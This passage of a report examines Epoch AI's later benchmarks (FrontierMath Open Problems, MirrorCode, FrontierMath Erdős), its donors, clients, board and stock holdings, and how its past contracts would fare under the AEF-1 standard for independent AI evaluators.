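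OpenAI's advantage is probably modest. Some verifiers only check whether whole numbers satisfy an equation, and a competitor could write those itself. Anyone can also email a proposed solution to Epoch, which will try to run the verifier on it. OpenAI mostly bought the ability to check a very large number of attempts automatically. That would be valuable for training if its models sometimes succeeded, but a model learns nothing from a problem on which every attempt fails. In the pilot, the models Epoch tried showed little promise on the unsolved problems.

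METR, the nonprofit that tests AI models, funded Epoch's next benchmark, MirrorCode, and developed it with Epoch (Rein, *MirrorCode*, 2026). In MirrorCode, a model has to rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code. The new version must produce exactly the same output as the original in a series of tests, some of which the model never sees. Rein announced preliminary results in April 2026, and the full launch followed in June (Epoch AI, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026).

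Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt a bioinformatics toolkit of about 16,000 lines in 14 hours for $251. Epoch believes an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks to do the same job. The models had probably seen the original code in training, since the programs are open source, but they also rebuilt several programs for which a separate check found no sign of memorisation. Epoch and METR published 22 of the 25 programs, along with the software that runs the tests, and kept three private.

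MirrorCode's tasks closely resemble those in "replication training", a method of training models that Mechanize's founders proposed in 2025. Epoch therefore released, for measurement, a small number of the kind of tasks its former colleagues wanted to produce in bulk. This probably does little harm, because a few dozen programs are far too few to train a leading model and the founders had already published the idea. MirrorCode does fulfil the promise of equitable access, but it does so by giving every developer the same help.

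FrontierMath Erdős, which Epoch released on 1 September 2026, is the most open of the four. Its 68 conjectures, all unsolved in August, come from the problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularised. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website cataloguing those problems, chose the ones he considered most interesting and difficult. Models must prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, so the benchmark doesn't need a secret answer key. They get $300 worth of computation and 72 hours per conjecture. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) links to the complete list of problems and the code.

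Disclosure is weaker here, because neither the announcement nor the accompanying paper names a funder. That would be acceptable if Epoch used its general funds, and a $600,000 grant for computing in July 2026 could have covered the bill. But one of the five models tested was a version of GPT-6 Astra that OpenAI had not yet released. Besides the standard run, which cost about $20,000, Epoch made many more attempts with that model alone, bringing the total to more than $220,000. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom calculated Astra's costs from the number of tokens it used and OpenAI's later prices, so the figure doesn't show what Epoch paid, or whether it paid at all. If OpenAI supplied the computation free, its contribution was larger than several of the donations on Epoch's list, and Epoch should have told readers.

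Nothing in the scoring suggests favouritism. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so Epoch's software measured the model's spending at roughly half the true rate and let it run with almost twice its intended budget. Astra solved three problems in that run, but Adamczewski and Bloom recalculated the costs, found that one solution had cost $405, and excluded it. This lowered Astra's score from 4% to 3%, though it was the only model that had solved any problems.

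Open problems do not stay useful as a test for long. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that 17 of the 68 problems had been solved by 29 October, many of them by OpenAI in a single release of more than 700 proofs. OpenAI had no private access to the benchmark. Future models may learn these solutions in training, and Epoch can then compare those models only on problems that were still open when their training data ended.

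| Benchmark | Owner | Who paid | Who has access | Disclosure at release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (July 2025) | OpenAI, if the usual rule for commissioned work applies | OpenAI | 2 problems public; OpenAI has 28 more; Epoch withholds 20 | Funder named |
| FrontierMath: Open Problems (pilot early 2026, full version July 2026) | Epoch | Schmidt Sciences for the pilot; verifier sales, so far only to OpenAI | Problems public; verifiers on sale to anyone | Funder and buyer named |
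| MirrorCode (June 2026) | Not stated | METR | 22 programs public; 3 private | Funder named |
| FrontierMath Erdős (September 2026) | Not stated | Not stated | Everything public | No funder named |

Epoch has kept its promise of equitable access in all three projects that the promise covered. It clearly kept its promise of ownership for Open Problems. For MirrorCode and the Erdős set, ownership matters much less because most or all of the material is public. The promise to contributors is the hardest for outsiders to check, since only the contributors know what Epoch told them. No complaint like the one meemi made in January 2025 has surfaced about the later projects.

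In October 2026 Epoch had a new benchmark, InnovationEval, which tests whether AI can automate AI research. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, gives the short answer as "not yet". Richard Ngo had warned against publishing this kind of test, but Epoch has not become more cautious about what it measures. In the same newsletter, Epoch announced Benchmark Reviews, in which it audits the quality of AI benchmarks. Epoch has relevant experience, having found errors in 42% of FrontierMath, but it will be judging tests that compete with its own.

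### The board, the clients and the shares

Early in 2025 Epoch left its fiscal sponsor, which had provided its legal home, and became an independent nonprofit with its own board. In January 2026 the directors were Sevilla, Tom Davidson, Ajeya Cotra and Maria de la Lama. Davidson and Cotra had both worked for Open Philanthropy, Epoch's main donor. This helped the board understand what the donor wanted, but made it less clearly suited to question Epoch's relationship with the donor.

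Epoch now lists its clients as well as its donors, with dates but no amounts. For AI companies the entries are:

| Company | Work |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Developing FrontierMath (2024/25); auditing FrontierMath's data (2026); verifiers for Open Problems (2026) |
| Google DeepMind | A joint report (2024/25); model evaluations (2025); testing the AI co-mathematician on FrontierMath (2026) |
| xAI | Model evaluations (2025) |
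| Anthropic | A small pilot for a new benchmark (2024) |

OpenAI first noticed the errors, owns most of the FrontierMath problems, and apparently also paid Epoch for the audit that looked for more errors. That makes the audit less independent than press reports implied. But the outcome gives little reason for suspicion, because it embarrassed Epoch most and left the ranking of the models broadly unchanged.

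xAI and Google DeepMind each commissioned Epoch to evaluate the mathematical ability of their own models, Grok 4 and Gemini Deep Think. Google DeepMind also paid for *AI in 2030*, a report in which Epoch examined possible obstacles to training ever larger models and found that developers could probably overcome each of them. The conclusion suits a company that is spending heavily on such models. Epoch names the sponsor, so readers can make their own allowance, but a reader who meets the finding in a newspaper may never see the name.

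Another Google project bears on the charge that Epoch's research helps developers. Google DeepMind commissioned a paper on the "Rosetta Stone" method, which combines results from many benchmarks into one scale, even when models were tested on different benchmarks. Epoch based its own index of AI capabilities on this method. Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind, told Epoch that the company was using the method on its internal models, where it "supports a wide variety of decision-making". He also said colleagues were trying to extend it to forecast dangerous capabilities. Shah did not mention any particular decision, and some of the uses may make AI safer. Still, this is the clearest public statement by a developer that Epoch's work informs its internal decisions.

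It is hard to tell how much Epoch depends on such clients. It reported raising $10.3 million from donors and collaborators in 2025 and carrying out 13 commissioned projects and consultations. The donations it lists for that year add up to almost $10 million, not counting a Schmidt Sciences grant whose size Epoch has not published. If Epoch counted all the listed donations in full, only about $345,000 remains for that grant, small donations and paid work combined. Even if all of that were paid work, it would come to less than $27,000 per project, which seems too little for an organisation that says it charges at least what industry consultants do. Perhaps Epoch counted only the part of its largest grant that arrived in 2025, in which case the clients' share could be much larger.

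Since June 2025, Epoch has also asked, before accepting a client, whether it will have full editorial independence over anything it publishes. Its 2024 contract with OpenAI would have met that standard for publishing scores but not for naming the sponsor.

Epoch also invests part of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks. An older version of its *Our Funding* page mentions this under the heading "Conflict of Interest". The current version mentions it in an FAQ instead and adds that the shares are part of a diversified portfolio. Epoch's reasoning is that if AI advances quickly, the shares will rise just when its work matters most, giving it more money to spend on that work.

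This makes sense as a hedge, but it gives Epoch a financial interest in AI companies doing well, and Epoch publishes research that investors read. Its clients include the hedge fund Bridgewater and an investment arm of Sequoia Capital. The seriousness of the conflict depends on which shares Epoch holds and how many, which it does not disclose. If, for example, it held $2 million in chip stocks and they doubled, the gain would equal 40% of its 2025 spending.

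### What the donors did

Epoch does not seem to have lost its audience over either dispute. Its website had 987,000 active users in 2025, more than four times as many as the year before. In a survey Epoch ran, Abigail Olvera of the Golden Gate Institute for AI called it "highly trusted by all camps", at least among people working on federal policy in Washington. Epoch chose which replies to publish, so her reply is weak evidence about whether others had stopped trusting it.

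The donors did not leave either. The table shows the donations of $70,000 or more that Epoch lists from January 2025 on.

| Date | Donor | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Jaan Tallinn | $600,000 | General support |
| January 2025 | Likith Govindaiah | $400,000 | General support |
| January 2025 | Leopold Aschenbrenner | $200,000 | Pilot for a new benchmark |
| March 2025 | Coefficient Giving | $70,000 | Improvements to FrontierMath |
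| April 2025 | Coefficient Giving | $8,500,000 | General support |
| September 2025 | Sentinel Bio | $85,000 | Tracking biological AI models |
| December 2025 | Girish Sastry | $100,000 | Robotics research |
| December 2025 | Schmidt Sciences | Not published | Pilot of Open Problems |
| March 2026 | Coefficient Giving | $2,740,000 | Public tracker of data centres |
| May 2026 | Survival and Flourishing Fund | $195,000 | General support |
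| July 2026 | Coefficient Giving | $600,000 | Computing |
| October 2026 | Coefficient Giving | $22,732,096 | General support |
| October 2026 | Survival and Flourishing Fund | $451,000 | General support |

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has given Epoch about $34.6 million since March 2025, compared with $13.2 million in the three years before. The October 2026 grant is larger than everything it had given Epoch up to the end of 2025. The grant would cover about four and a half years of spending at the 2025 rate, though Epoch is growing and will presumably spend it faster.

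It is unclear whether the $8.5 million grant came before or after Mechanize launched on April 17, 2025, because Epoch's list gives only the month of the grant. Even an exact date might not settle the order, since Epoch and Good Ventures give different dates for the previous grant, perhaps because they record different steps, such as a decision and a formal award. A grant of this size normally takes weeks or months to prepare, so Coefficient Giving had probably done most of that work before the public learned of Mechanize. It may have known privately that staff were leaving.

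By October 2026, Coefficient Giving had had eighteen months to consider Mechanize and the FrontierMath contract, and it made its largest grant to Epoch by far. About 90% of the money it has given Epoch since March 2025 was general support, which leaves Epoch free to choose its projects. Neither side has announced conditions about departing staff, Epoch's work for AI companies or the ownership of benchmarks, though they may have agreed some in private.

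Coefficient Giving has not publicly explained the increase either. Luke Muehlhauser, its managing director for AI governance and policy, came closest to giving a reason in the same survey. He wrote that when advanced AI will arrive is a key question for the organisation's grants, and that its staff often use figures from Epoch's reports to estimate this. This fits Sevilla's belief that the donor mainly wanted evidence for its own forecasts. A donor with that aim had no strong reason to stop funding Epoch, because Epoch was still producing the data after the founders of Mechanize had left.

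The small grant of March 2025 had a similar purpose. Two months after the row over OpenAI's secret funding, Open Philanthropy responded by helping to make the scores easier to interpret. Longterm Wiki's *Epoch AI — FrontierMath Benchmark Improvements*, which reproduces the funder's note, describes a tournament in which human mathematicians would attempt some of the problems, to allow comparison with AI scores. The grant was also meant to pay for checks that the tests captured everything the models could do.

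There is no public record of a donor withdrawing in protest. Govindaiah and Aschenbrenner do not appear again as donors after January 2025, but it is normal for individuals to donate only once, so this doesn't show what they thought of Epoch. Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has long worried about AI risk, does not reappear under his own name, but he does much of his giving through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which made its first listed donations to Epoch in 2026.

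Epoch has made little progress towards the goal it set in 2023 of depending less on one donor. Since March 2025, Coefficient Giving has supplied about 98% of the donations for which Epoch lists amounts, compared with 99% up to April 2024.

### AEF-1 and the argument about independent evaluators

By late 2026 other organisations faced the questions that critics had put to Epoch. AI companies had begun to admit outside evaluators, some of whom worked inside the companies. The AI Evaluator Forum tried to define when such evaluators count as independent. Transluce's *AI Evaluator Forum*, an invitation to the group's public launch in San Diego, describes the group as a network of organisations that evaluate AI in the public interest and promises a new standard. That standard, AEF-1, is a document of about 19 pages that sets minimum conditions for independent evaluations.

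The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman attacked the project in two blog posts. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argued that wealthy people invest in AI companies and fund charities that pay for the evaluators, and that staff move freely among the companies, charities and evaluators. He asked how people would feel if oil companies and their investors had set up the bodies that inspect oil companies. He said the public has to be able to trust an evaluator, and that an evaluator cannot create that trust by calling itself independent. He did not accuse individuals of dishonesty.

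Some people involved in the Forum pointed Bak-Coleman to AEF-1, but it did not reassure him. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) compared it with scientific journals' rules. A checklist question in AEF-1 covers evaluation staff who "simultaneously work for the system provider or its direct competitors". Someone who left the company last month, or who has a job offer from it, can answer no. The journal PNAS treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant. Bak-Coleman also objected that AEF-1 bars a company from controlling its own evaluator but does not expressly bar a competitor from doing so, and that it does not address an evaluator's fear of losing access for future evaluations.

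One of Bak-Coleman's examples was an assessment of Anthropic in which the checklist's answer on simultaneous employment was "No", although an evaluator had been discussing a job with the company. This shows that the question is too narrow. But his source was METR's own disclosures section, so METR had told readers about the conflict that the checklist missed. His case about Goodfire, which assesses OpenAI and has taken investment from Anthropic, is weaker because, as he acknowledged, the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

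Epoch does not seem to belong to the Forum. Bak-Coleman counts twelve members and discusses several, including METR and Transluce, but does not mention Epoch. Epoch's funding page and its report on 2025 do not mention the Forum either. These omissions are not conclusive, but nothing suggests that Epoch has agreed to follow AEF-1.

The 2024 contract would have had a mixed result under the provisions Bak-Coleman quotes. AEF-1 requires that the company whose system is tested not exercise "organizational or financial control" over the evaluator. OpenAI owned the problems, but Epoch could test any model and publish any score. Epoch spent roughly $2.9 million in 2024, judging by its later figures, and estimates of FrontierMath's cost range from $190,000 to $1.1 million. OpenAI was therefore somewhere between a minor client and a very important one. Even on the highest estimate, most of Epoch's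 money came from elsewhere, so the contract would probably have met this requirement.

Epoch's first FrontierMath results, published in November 2024, would have failed AEF-1's requirement that evaluators clearly disclose potential conflicts of interest, because Epoch did not name OpenAI. The contract was partly at fault, because Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to name it and so could not guarantee disclosure. Epoch's test of o3 in April 2025 would have done much better, since Epoch had by then explained who owned the problems and who could see them. The standard would not cover the 25% score that OpenAI announced for o3, because OpenAI ran that test itself.

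The Mechanize case fits Bak-Coleman's criticism more closely. During their last weeks at Epoch, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil could have truthfully answered no to the question about simultaneous employment, because Mechanize neither provided the systems Epoch tested nor competed directly with a company that did. Only the general duty to disclose conflicts would have applied to them, and only if Epoch had considered a future supplier to have a conflict.
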